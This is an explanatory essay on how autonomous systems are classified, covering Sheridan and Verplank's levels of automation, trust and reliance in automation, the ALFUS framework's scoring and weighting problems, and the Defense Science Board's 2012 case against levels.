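# Defining autonomous systems by proficiency, trust and flexibility instead of levels of autonomy

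## Levels of autonomy, and how people misuse and disuse automation

An autonomous system is a machine that does some part of a task without a person directing each step. Autopilots, missile defence batteries, warehouse robots and software agents are all examples. They differ so much that engineers and regulators have long wanted a short way to state how autonomous each one is. They usually use a level of autonomy, which is a single position on an ordered scale from full human control to full machine control. *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* covers such scales from the end of the 1950s onwards. The best-known scale today is probably the one for driving automation in cars.

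In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, urged the department to abandon the scales. In 2019 a US Air Force report proposed judging autonomous systems by their proficiency, trustworthiness and flexibility instead. This framework is multidimensional, meaning that it describes a system by several attributes that need not be combined into one score. Whether such a framework works better than levels depends on what the levels were for and on what goes wrong when people work with automation.

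### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Designers first divided work between people and machines by asking which did each task better. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts published a list that credited people with improvisation and judgement, and machines with responding quickly to control signals and applying force smoothly. Function allocation means deciding which tasks, or parts of tasks, go to the human and which to the machine. A list like Fitts's encourages designers to assign each function entirely to a person or a machine.

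*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and the vehicles' arms and sensors. No one could yet build a fully autonomous machine for that environment. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank therefore suggested intermediate levels of automation, which would bring some of the benefits of autonomy without requiring full autonomy. They also suggested supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to a machine and then monitors it.

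Most later authors reproduce the ten levels in a condensed form, which runs roughly as follows.

| Level | The machine's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Finds the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Shortens the list to a few | Chooses from the short list and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Takes the advice or not, and acts |
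| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out once approved | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Chooses, waits for a limited time, then acts | Can veto during the wait |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program selects that | May or may not hear of it |
| 10 | Chooses and acts without reference to anyone | None |

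Suppose an underwater arm has to grip a lost instrument on the seabed. At level 3, the operator's screen shows three possible grip points. At level 5, it shows one, and the claw closes when the operator presses a key. At level 6, the claw closes after ten seconds unless the operator stops it. At level 8, the claw closes without waiting for the operator, who finds out only by asking.

The scale measures different things at different levels. The first four levels grade how much help the person gets in choosing, levels 5 and 6 concern consent, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. Johnson and colleagues, who base their case on the fuller original table, object that it mixes reasoning, decisions and actions, and they doubt that its order holds. Finding the options may influence the outcome more than selecting one, even though it seems the lesser job, if the machine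 filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they are.

Condensing the table also removed some of its content. The 1978 version ran to three pages and listed human functions beside computer functions, with arrows showing which depended on which. At level 6, the machine informed the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed version allows only a restricted time for a veto, which makes the operator's job very different. The condensed version also dropped the original title, which limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", and later researchers applied them to whole vehicles and whole teams.

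Johnson and colleagues illustrate the result of that stretch with the cars in the Urban Challenge, a driverless-vehicle competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A car that finished the course was fully autonomous at that task but might still have been far from autonomous at fetching groceries. Some of the cars that failed could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. They too would be fully autonomous if the task were only to follow an empty road. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if someone defines its task narrowly enough, so a level describes a machine together with a task and a situation.

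The word "autonomy" has two meanings that a single number cannot distinguish. Johnson and colleagues call them self-sufficiency, the ability to operate without outside help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine that can do every part of a job but starts only on command is self-sufficient but not self-directed. The scale might place it in the middle, which would understate its ability to do the job.

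Sheridan seems to have agreed with part of this. Johnson and colleagues quote his remark that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. His later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels were a reply to the popular view that a system was either automated or not, and that they were never intended in the 1978 work as guidance for design. The complaint that they give designers no guidance is therefore accurate, but it applies mainly to people who used the scale for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Using one number for a system that performs several functions is harder to defend.

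### Four stages, each with its own level

Sheridan co-wrote the best-known revision of the levels of autonomy. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. They offered the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and stressed that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work away from them.

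An email filter can be highly automated at some stages and not at others. For example, a filter might scan every incoming message, estimate how likely each is to be fraudulent, and put a warning banner on the suspicious ones. It is near the top of the scale for acquiring and analysing information, because it does both without human involvement. It is in the middle for choosing an action, because the banner amounts to a recommendation, and at the bottom for carrying out the action, because the user deletes the message.

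The same user also has a filing rule, written years ago, that moves everything from a certain address into a folder. Like the first filter, the rule collects its information automatically, but it analyses almost nothing and chooses nothing, because the user did both in advance. It then moves the messages without asking. The question of which filter is more autonomous has no sensible answer. When they fail, the first can mislead a user who is looking at the message, while the second can put an important message where the user never looks.

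The four-stage profile is more informative than a single level, but it still describes only how much of the work the machine does. A filter may analyse every message without help and be wrong about a third of them. Johnson and colleagues add that separating the types of activity leaves out what the person and the machine need from each other during the work. To approve an action sensibly, a person needs the reasoning behind it and some idea of the machine's confidence. Of two systems at level 5 for choosing an action, one may supply this information and the other may not.

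### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The second set of ideas starts from how people behave. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center, divided the ways people relate to automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse means that they rely on it too much, as seen in failures to monitor the machine and in biased decisions. Disuse means that people neglect or underuse automation. Abuse means that designers and managers automate functions and put the results into service without proper regard for the effect on human performance.

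The classic cases of misuse come from transport. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, cites pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take manual control as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. It also cites the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Lee and See define misuse slightly more broadly than Parasuraman and Riley do, to cover any inappropriate reliance in which people unknowingly violate assumptions critical to the automation. By that definition, running an autopilot in conditions it was not designed for is misuse even if nothing goes wrong. The most common form of misuse is over-reliance, in which a person accepts the automation's output or leaves it unmonitored when it is wrong or likely to be.

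The problem also occurs in newer fields. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists harms to users and bystanders that range from false legal accusations to death.

Disuse attracts less attention than misuse because the harm is a missed benefit. Lee and See give the example of paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the help the controllers could have given them. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse and attribute many of them to designers who ignored the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs.

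Suppose that an alarm detects 99% of dangerous conditions and sounds falsely on 5% of safe occasions, and that the danger is present on one occasion in a thousand. Over 100,000 occasions there are 100 real dangers, and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also sounds falsely on 4,995 of the 99,900 safe occasions, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is genuine. An operator who starts to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false, but will eventually ignore a genuine warning.

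Abuse differs from the other three because it happens before the operator arrives. Parasuraman and Riley observe that it tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the automation. For example, designers might automate everything they can in a control room and leave one person to watch for rare faults, so the job consists of whatever they could not automate. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An operator who fails to notice a fault in such a room has misused the automation, but the design was already flawed before the operator's shift began.

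*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats misuse and disuse as errors that individual operators make when choosing between an automated method and a manual one. People may fail to notice that they have a choice, or they may misjudge how useful each method would be. Training can address the first error quite directly, but to avoid the second, operators need to know how well the machine performs.

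Riley's experiments suggest that people's use of automation can depend only loosely on its reliability. According to MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, participants had to classify characters as letters or numbers while also returning a marker to its target after random disturbances. They could hand the classification to an automated aid that was correct either 90% of the time or 50%, which is no better than chance. Among undergraduates, the proportion who used the aid ranged from 35% under normal conditions to 50% under high workload. These figures combine the useful aid with the useless one, so they do not by themselves measure disuse. The proportion did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-on experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

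Lee and See cite Riley's finding that pilots relied on automation more than students did, and they connect it with pilots' long familiarity with automated equipment. If that familiarity explains the difference, reliance depends partly on the user's history, which a description of the machine doesn't include.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The study of automation has to distinguish trust, trustworthiness and reliance, all of which everyday speech calls "trust". Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, whether or not that willingness is justified. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the system that justify depending on it. Reliance is the act of depending on the system, such as accepting a recommendation or leaving the autopilot engaged.

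Researchers have not always kept to these distinctions. Lee and See collected definitions of trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, and a state of vulnerability. They defined it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and argued that the willingness to depend grows out of that attitude. The vocabulary has kept growing since, and Mehrotra et al. (2024) list "warranted trust" and "justified trust" among the keywords of their systematic review of appropriate trust.

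Trust is the second step in a four-step sequence borrowed from social psychology. A person first forms beliefs about the automation from experience, its displays or what colleagues have said about it. These beliefs shape the person's trust, which is an attitude. Trust leads to an intention to rely or not to rely on the automation, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit. The last steps can fail even when an operator trusts the automation, because there may be no time to engage it or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so watching what people do is not a safe way to measure how much they trust the automation.

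A general disposition to trust is also not a good predictor of misuse. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire on complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected only 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a question for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

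Safety depends on how well trust matches the system's capability, which is called calibration. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust and can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is distrust and can lead to disuse. A campaign to make operators trust a poor system would therefore do harm.

Calibration alone is a coarse measure of trust, and Lee and See add resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If one fraud filter catches 70% of fraudulent messages and another catches 99%, a user who trusts them almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A user with high functional specificity might trust the filter to catch crude mass mailings but doubt that it will catch a message forged to look like a colleague's. With high temporal specificity,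 the same user would trust it less in the week after a new type of fraud appears.

Lee and See sort the information people need for these judgements into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within their intent. A track record is the easiest of these to collect, but trust based on performance alone tends to be fragile. A track record also gives little warning when conditions change, because it was measured under the earlier ones.

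### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose a filter classifies 100 doubtful messages as genuine or fraudulent, and a user accepts or overrides each classification. The filter is right 90 times and wrong 10 times.

| | Filter right | Filter wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 81 | 8 | 89 |
| User overrides | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of the filter's errors that the user accepts, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The under-reliance rate is the share of the filter's correct verdicts that the user overrides, which is 9 out of 90, or 10%. The rates have different denominators, and either can change without the other. A more alert user might accept only 2 of the 10 errors and still override 9 correct verdicts, which would lower over-reliance to 20% and leave under-reliance at 10%. A more suspicious but no more perceptive user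 might override 45 correct verdicts and still accept 8 errors, which would raise under-reliance to 50% and leave over-reliance at 80%.

The first user accepted 89 verdicts from a filter that was right 90 times, but hardly distinguished good verdicts from bad ones. Someone who accepted verdicts at random, at any fixed frequency, would have expected over-reliance and under-reliance rates that add up to 100%. For example, accepting 70% of all verdicts at random would give an expected 70% over-reliance and 30% under-reliance. The first user's rates add up to 90%, which is only slightly better than chance. In Lee and See's terms, the user has roughly the right amount of trust overall but too little specificity.

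Human supervision makes the results worse in this case, since the user and filter together are right 81 + 2 = 83 times and the filter alone is right 90 times. Because there are only two possible verdicts, overriding a wrong verdict makes it right and overriding a right one makes it wrong. Overriding therefore improves the count only if the user corrects more errors than they introduce. This user introduces 9, so they would have to correct all 10 of the filter's errors to do better than the filter alone, and then only by one message. The count treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they seldom are. If an accepted error could empty a bank account and a needless override only loses a newsletter, a good deal of under-reliance may be justified.

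All three users have the same filter at level 5 of the ten-point scale, where it recommends a verdict and waits for approval. At that level, each of the two rates could be anywhere from zero to 100%. From level 7, the machine acts before anyone can refuse, so the rates need a new definition, and relying on the machine means leaving it switched on. Experiments are needed to find out whether changing the level tends to move people's behaviour in one direction. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the researcher David Kaber that existing models of types and levels of automation may describe operators in complex systems poorly.

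A level of autonomy can describe how a machine and a person divide authority over a decision, if the decision is specified. A purchasing officer also needs to know how often the machine will be wrong where it will be used. The operator needs to recognise the bad cases in time to act, and an accident investigator needs to establish whether the operator had a fair chance of doing so.

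## ALFUS: one level computed from three measurements

A level of autonomy means little without a task and a situation. Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) was an attempt to include both in the level. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began sponsoring the work in 2003. The plan was to measure a machine's independence from people, the complexity of its missions and the complexity of its surroundings, and to derive a level from the three measurements. The engineers who developed ALFUS came to have doubts about combining the measurements into one level.

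### Why NIST started it

By 2003, US agencies had begun writing their own autonomy scales. In its draft report of the first ALFUS meeting, NIST mentioned one from the Air Force Research Laboratory and another from the Army Science Board, and called for a consistent approach across government. The Army board's scale, reproduced in Huang's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, started at 0 with manual control "like a remote controlled toy" and put a cruise missile at 4. The same number could mean different things on different agencies' scales, which made it awkward to write requirements or judge bids.

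More than 20 government organisations presented their needs at the first workshop in July 2003, and the group had held 17 workshops by the end of 2007. The group's first partner was Future Combat Systems, an Army programme that needed the same definitions and included the Defense Department's largest family of robots at the time.

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes a machine by the missions it can perform, the environments it can perform them in, and how far it can do so without people. It uses the example of a washing machine to explain why measuring human involvement alone is not enough. A washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle, but that does not make it highly autonomous, because its job is simple and conditions inside the drum are fairly predictable.

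### The three axes

Each axis has its own set of metrics, and the main ones are as follows.

| Axis | Kinds of metric |
|---|---|
| Human independence | Share of mission time in which people intervene; share of the plan that people prepare; level at which people give commands, from a whole mission down to a single motor; operator's workload |
| Mission complexity | Number of subtasks and layers of subtasks; number of decisions and how they depend on each other; collaboration; planning during the mission; awareness of the situation |
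| Environmental complexity | Terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference; how quickly conditions change; how many of the available moves are correct |

Some of these are easy to measure. If an operator steers a robot for 12 minutes of an hour-long mission, the intervention ratio is 20%. Workload is harder to measure. Huang and colleagues suggest grading it as low, medium or high, but don't settle whether to judge it by the number of screens, the number of mouse clicks or how long the operator can look away.

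Their most ambitious metric for the environment is the solution ratio, which divides the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would serve its mission. In a flat, empty field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only 4 of 20 possible moves are acceptable, the ratio is 5, and if none is, it is infinite. A vehicle on a bridge may have a ratio of 1 whether the bridge is wide or barely fits the vehicle's wheels, so Huang and colleagues add a separate grade for how difficult each solution is to carry out.

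An environment can also be hard for one machine and easy for another. A large ground vehicle can cross a wide ditch that would stop a small one, while the small one can use a narrow bridge. Ranking the two vehicles on the environmental axis alone requires deciding how much ditches and bridges matter.

### From metrics to a level

To score a machine, an evaluator chooses the relevant metrics and their weights. The evaluator then breaks the mission into tasks and subtasks, scores the smallest subtasks on each metric, and averages the results up through the tasks to give the whole mission a score on each axis.

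Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a reconnaissance mission. One subtask, moving to a position at a safe distance, scores 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on another with weight 1.2. They calculate (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. A true weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. With their method, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11. The example also breaks their interim rule, which allowed only weights of zero and one until the group had agreed on guidelines. They had not settled whether the weights should add up to a fixed total.

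Averaging was only one option for combining the metrics, and Huang lists three for the mission axis. Adding the metrics and rescaling the total is simple, but a machine with a respectable 7 may still respond much too slowly. Taking the lowest metric as the score prevents this, but it makes development expensive because every metric has to be good. A hybrid would add the metrics within four groups, which appear to correspond to observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and then use the lowest group's score.

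The group also tried several ways to turn the three axes into a summary level between 0 and 10. One was a reference table of low, middle and high bands on each axis, which users would use to define their own levels. On the human independence axis, people interacted with the machine 36% to 65% of the time in the middle band and 6% to 35% of the time in the high band.

Another, which Huang and colleagues present as a hypothesis, reduced each axis to a score from 0 to 3 and added the three scores. Level 6 could then mean 2 + 2 + 2 or 3 + 3 + 0. Since a zero for human independence means remote control, a robot that a person steers throughout a difficult mission on difficult terrain could be at level 6. Three years earlier, according to NIST's *ALFUS Workshop #7 Summary* (2004), the group's participants had agreed that remote control was the lowest level however complex the mission, and had given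 the other two axes a weight of zero in that case. The 2004 rule would put the same robot at the bottom of the scale instead of above the middle.

By December 2007 the group had narrowed the term "level of autonomy" to the human-independence axis, with the other two axes as context. It called the three together "contextual autonomous capability". Huang and colleagues still allowed for a single index, a weighted average of the axes, but thought it probably over-simplified. They also asked whether a designer should treat scores of 5, 5 and 5 as equivalent to 2, 5 and 8, or to 7, 2 and 6, since each set adds to 15. They left the question for further investigation.

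### What the group finished and what people used

The vocabulary was the most complete part of ALFUS. The group published its definitions in 2004, and Huang edited a second version, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008). By 2007, a Defense Department safety guide and standards from ASTM International, a private standards body, had adopted or cited the definitions. In January 2008 the group became a committee of SAE, an engineering society that publishes technical standards. SAE now lists the resulting standard, *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2025), as "Stabilized", meaning it no longer reviews the document periodically.

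The scoring system remained a prototype. Contractors for Future Combat Systems built it as an Excel workbook and demonstrated it in October 2004 on the driving task of the Army's autonomous navigation system. The contractors asked for more specific guidelines on weights and scores. Three years later, Huang and colleagues had put the tool aside until the group could agree on the metrics. They still had no scale for the solution ratio and listed the summary model among their unfinished tasks.

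People found uses for the three axes without a finished formula. At the same workshop, David Knichel described using them to set out requirements for a decontamination robot. He compared the result to a thumbnail sketch and said the exercise forced developers to think their requirements through. Bob Smith of the Air Force Research Laboratory applied the mission metrics to unmanned aircraft operating around an airfield. He found that the aircraft might need a very high level of collaboration but make few branching decisions, because their plans were mostly sequential. Averaging the two measurements would have made the mission look moderately complex and hidden the difference between them, which engineers needed to know.

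### Why the weights decide the ranking

Suppose an evaluator has scored two robots from 0 to 10 on each axis. All the scores in this example are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Human independence | 9 | 4 |
| Mission complexity | 3 | 7 |
| Environmental complexity | 3 | 6 |
| Average with equal weights | 5.0 | 5.67 |
| Average with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 6.6 | 5.0 |

With equal weights, B ranks above A. With the same measurements, A ranks above B if human independence has a weight of 0.6 and the other two axes have 0.2 each. If the other two axes share the remaining weight equally, A moves ahead when the weight on human independence passes about 0.41, which is not far from an equal third.

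The measurements alone don't determine whether A or B ranks higher, because A is better on one axis and B is better on the other two. Several dimensions give only a partial ordering, in which some pairs cannot be ranked without weights. A third robot, C, with scores of 5, 8 and 7, beats B on every axis, so it ranks higher than B under any set of weights. But ranking C against A requires weights, because A is still more independent of people.

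Pairs like A and B are likely to be common. If scores on the three axes were unrelated and never tied, one robot would beat the other on every axis in only a quarter of pairs. With six axes, the proportion would fall to one in 32. Real scores are probably related to some extent, which would make clear winners more frequent, but adding axes still tends to make them rarer.

The result also depends on how the scale is spaced. An average treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, although Huang and colleagues accept that the steps between levels of autonomy may be unequal. If a different committee had spaced the scale for human independence so that A scored 6 instead of 9 and B still scored 4, A would still be the more independent robot. But with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A's overall score would now be 4.8, below B's 5.0.

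Later researchers kept looking for a single number. *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2013) proposed a non-contextual score, which leaves out the mission and environment and is based on tests of the machine and its components. *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) applied this approach to seven drones and found that some ways of combining features produced different rankings from the same data. It adopted a weighted product, which raises each feature to the power of its weight and multiplies the results.

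A product has an advantage when features come in different units, because changing a range from kilometres to miles multiplies every drone's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The weights still have to be chosen, though, and they can change the ranking. With equal weights, B scores 5.5 and A scores 4.3, but with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A scores 5.8 and B scores 4.9.

### The case for a summary

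The people who wanted a summary level had practical reasons. Military users told the group that they had struggled for years to find a common way to state requirements, and that they needed one they could explain to decision-makers. NIST also recorded a suggestion that a senior programme manager could use the levels as a guide to risk when allocating funds. A single level could also help a buyer or commander who has to choose one robot over another.

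A buyer who refuses to state weights still implies them by choosing a system. If the other two axes matter equally, choosing A for its scores implies a weight of at least 0.41 on human independence. Stating this weight lets an engineer or a commander object that it is too high. This is a good argument for explicit weights, but it supports publishing them with the three scores rather than publishing the level alone. In its 2019 proposal, the Air Force kept the dimensions but chose not to derive a level from them.

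A single level ranks two systems correctly when one beats the other on every axis, as C beats B. It can also be useful when the weights follow from a stated mission. Suppose a base needs twenty robots to patrol a flat, fenced depot and has one operator for all of them. The operator can give each robot little attention and the route is easy, so a weight of 0.6 on human independence is defensible and A is the better choice.

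The depot's figures would mislead a rescue team. Suppose work in collapsed buildings requires at least 3 for human independence, 5 for mission complexity and 6 for environmental complexity. With the depot's weights, these requirements average 4.0. A's summary score of 6.6 is well above that average, but A falls two points short on mission complexity and three on environmental complexity. B meets every requirement, although its summary score is only 5.0. Huang and colleagues proposed that risk grows with the gap, on any axis, between what a mission requires and what a machine can do. The rescue team should therefore check each axis against its minimum before averaging the scores.

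## The Defense Science Board's case against levels, 2012

The ALFUS group had tried to replace many autonomy scales with one. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), published in July, recommended abandoning such scales. Murphy and Shields (2012) chaired the task force that wrote the report. Their *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* lists twelve members, including three retired generals and admirals and David Woods, who studies how people and machines work together.

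The task force found that the services underused functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing, waypoint navigation, and automatic return to base when the radio link fails. This was its main concern. It blamed poor design, hurried deployment and operators' lack of trust, and thought the debate about levels was making the problem worse.

The Defense Science Board's members reviewed many studies of levels of autonomy that the Department of Defense had funded, and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". They also saw the military services, and even groups within one service, spend heavily on rival definitions. The board cites a 1992 book by Sheridan and remarks that most of the efforts seemed to rely on popularised versions of his early work. It does not discuss the studies individually, so a reader cannot check how common the mistakes were.

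### Testing the objections

The Board's main complaint is that levels draw attention to the computer rather than to its collaboration with the operator. This is not true of every scale, since Sheridan and Verplank's middle levels describe exchanges between the operator and the computer. But no level measures how well the two work together.

Some planners hoped that one person would soon manage many drones, much as an air traffic controller manages many flights. The Defense Science Board calls this a fallacy, because each of the controller's flights has a pilot who stays in charge when something breaks. The operator of several drones has to take over as pilot of whichever one fails, perhaps without knowing what state it is in. A DARPA programme had shown one operator controlling four aircraft in normal conditions, but it had not explored serious failures or sudden changes. Four such aircraft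 could have the same high level of autonomy whether their displays made the handover to the operator easy or nearly impossible. To that extent, the objection applies to any single scale, and also to a set of scales if none of them measures the handover.

The Board also argues that levels imply machines have discrete levels of intelligence. Sheridan and Verplank's levels don't imply this, because they grade authority. A timer that opens a valve at noon without consulting anyone is at level 10, but it has no intelligence. It is fair to criticize any scale with steps for being discrete, but the problem is not very serious, since a designer can add more steps or use a continuous score.

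The Defense Science Board describes autonomy as a continuum. At one end a person makes every decision, and at the other the computer performs many functions under high-level supervision only. Because a continuum still ranks systems by degree, the Board rejects discrete levels more clearly than it rejects degrees of autonomy. A drone that navigates with almost no help but needs a person to release its weapons has no single place on this continuum, just as it has no single level.

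The most damaging objection is that levels imply a vehicle can run at one level for a whole mission. A drone could use four levels in one flight, two of them at the same time. A pilot steers it off the runway (level 1). Over the search area, it follows its waypoints and reports each turn (level 7), while its software recommends an object for the camera to follow and the sensor operator decides whether to follow it (level 4). If the radio link then fails, the drone flies home without consulting anyone (level 10).

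The example rules out a single level for a whole vehicle, but not other uses of levels. The levels in the example cause no difficulty because each applies to one function at one moment. Parasuraman and colleagues had already moved partway towards this approach by grading four stages of work separately. Like Johnson and colleagues, the Board blames later readers, not Sheridan, for applying his levels to entire vehicles.

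The last main objection concerns road maps. The services had turned levels into development plans, with milestones for the computer functions each level needed. The Defense Science Board argues that this produced separate functions instead of a resilient capability, and that the services had to fill the gaps with extra staff. For example, a contractor who has to reach level 6 by a certain date could pass the milestone by adding a ten-second veto, even if the operator's screen doesn't show enough to judge the action. The fault there is in how the scale is used, since a milestone that doesn't mention levels, such as "install automatic landing", would invite the same mistake.

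The Board offers little evidence for this objection. It names no programme that became brittle because it followed a road map of levels, and it attributes the drones' staffing problem to other causes. The services rushed prototypes to war, the developers had built them as remotely operated aircraft with little thought for what the computer might take over, and troops then used them in ways nobody had planned.

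The Board adds that levels feed commanders' fears of machines acting without control. It replies that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. The concern is plausible, since a scale whose top level is a machine that ignores humans invites people to think engineers intend to build one. If levels do feed these fears, they could make commanders less willing to use autonomous systems, though the Board offers no evidence on how much of the services' reluctance came from the scales.

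### Is autonomy all or nothing?

Newman (2020) goes further than the Board in *Coming to Terms*, a commentary in the aviation magazine *Vertiflite*. He argues that a machine performs a given task either autonomously or under supervision, with nothing in between. Someone who watches and is able and willing to intervene is supervising, even if they never touch the controls. If nobody is watching, or if those watching can't intervene, the machine is autonomous. A rover on Mars is autonomous because radio signals take too long for anyone to steer it in real time. The difficulty of the task doesn't matter, so a modern lift can be autonomous too.

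On this view, autonomy is something users grant to the automation that developers create, not a property of the device. A user may grant it in good weather and withdraw it in a storm. Newman still uses a scale, but he calls it levels of automation and puts autonomy at the top.

Newman's disagreement with the Defense Science Board is partly about words. The Board counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, and holds that people supervise all autonomous systems at some level. Newman regards "supervised autonomy" as an oxymoron. The Board also criticises the "all or nothing" view that a whole vehicle must be either remotely controlled or fully autonomous. Newman doesn't hold that view, because he treats a mission as a mixture of supervised and unsupervised tasks.

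The claim holds only if supervision is also all or nothing, but in practice it has degrees. Suppose one operator supervises twenty drones, watching each for three minutes an hour. By Newman's test, each drone is supervised for three minutes and autonomous for 57. An operator with four drones could watch each for fifteen minutes. The two arrangements differ in how long each drone is supervised, which is a difference of degree. The test also puts an operator who has two seconds to stop an action in the same class as one who has an hour.

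Newman's definition of trust has a similar problem. He holds that a person who trusts a machine does not need to verify what it does. But Lee and See's idea of calibration requires degrees of trust, so that an operator can trust a machine slightly less in fog and check it slightly more often.

His emphasis on the user is still useful. An operator who stops watching a machine makes it autonomous, even if its designers expected constant supervision. A level taken from the design documents would not show the change, and many cases of over-reliance begin this way.

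### Three views instead of a level

The Defense Science Board wanted designers to decide openly how to divide mental tasks between the computer and the human. It proposed a framework with three views as a candidate for the Department of Defense to refine.

The cognitive echelon view is about whose work the automation supports. The pilot and sensor operator control the vehicle, its sensors and its communications. The section leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles. The mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for contingencies. A person, a computer or both can perform each function at each echelon. The Board found most of the autonomy at the lowest echelon, where it helped to fly aircraft and point sensors, while commanders' staff still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand.

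The mission dynamics view covers when automation helps during a mission. Before a flight, software can plan the route, prepare for emergencies and set limits on what the aircraft may do without permission. During the flight, it can follow waypoints and check whether the plan still makes sense. At the end, it can land the aircraft and sort the data. The Board found that most effort had gone into the parts of a mission where everything goes to plan.

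The trade-space view asks what a new capability might make worse. It covers five trades.

| Trade | What designers have to balance | Benefit | Unintended consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best results on expected missions against resilience in unexpected ones | More precise results in familiar situations | Brittleness |
| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | Sensible use of computing power | The system keeps to a wrong plan or struggles to revise it |
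| Impact | Central against distributed action | Action at the right echelon | High cost of coordination |
| Perspectives | Local against global views | Area covered in suitable detail | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Risk management that fits the mission and builds trust | Collaboration and coordination break down |

Elsewhere the Board's list of definitions swaps the meanings of impact and perspectives, but its fuller discussion agrees with the table.

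In the plans trade, for example, an aircraft programmed to assume that a convoy will stay on the main road needs less computing power to follow it. But if the convoy turns off, that assumption may prevent the software from detecting that its plan has failed. Improving the software's efficiency on the main road would not help and might make the problem worse.

### The Predator example

The Board illustrates the trade-offs with the Predator, an armed surveillance drone. The Board's figures are scattered, and those for fitness refer only to unmanned aircraft in general, but together they show how a successful machine can create more work for people.

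Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air for reconnaissance and finding targets. Demand rose to 85 patrols, 24 hours a day, with broader sensor coverage, which was more than the designers had provided for. The Defense Science Board reports that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. At that rate, 20 patrols would need 3,400 people and 85 would need 14,450. The Air Force was running about 57 patrols and aimed for 65 by 2013. In terms of the fitness trade, the services were using an aircraft suited to one mission for another, and they added staff to compensate.

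For perspectives, the Board reports that the growth in Predator data required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Better cameras produced more data without making the important information easier to find. An appendix forecast that new wide-area sensors would raise the number of analysts for each patrol from 19 to as many as 2,000.

The responsibility trade concerns take-off and landing, which crews still handled. The Board states that "30% of the costs of operating the Predator could be reduced" if the aircraft took over both. It does not explain whether the total cost would fall by 30% or whether 30% of the cost could be reduced by some amount. The technology already existed, so this was a case of disuse. The Board lists avoidable friendly-fire incidents among the warning signs for the same trade and cites research on the deaths involving the Patriot missile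 system.

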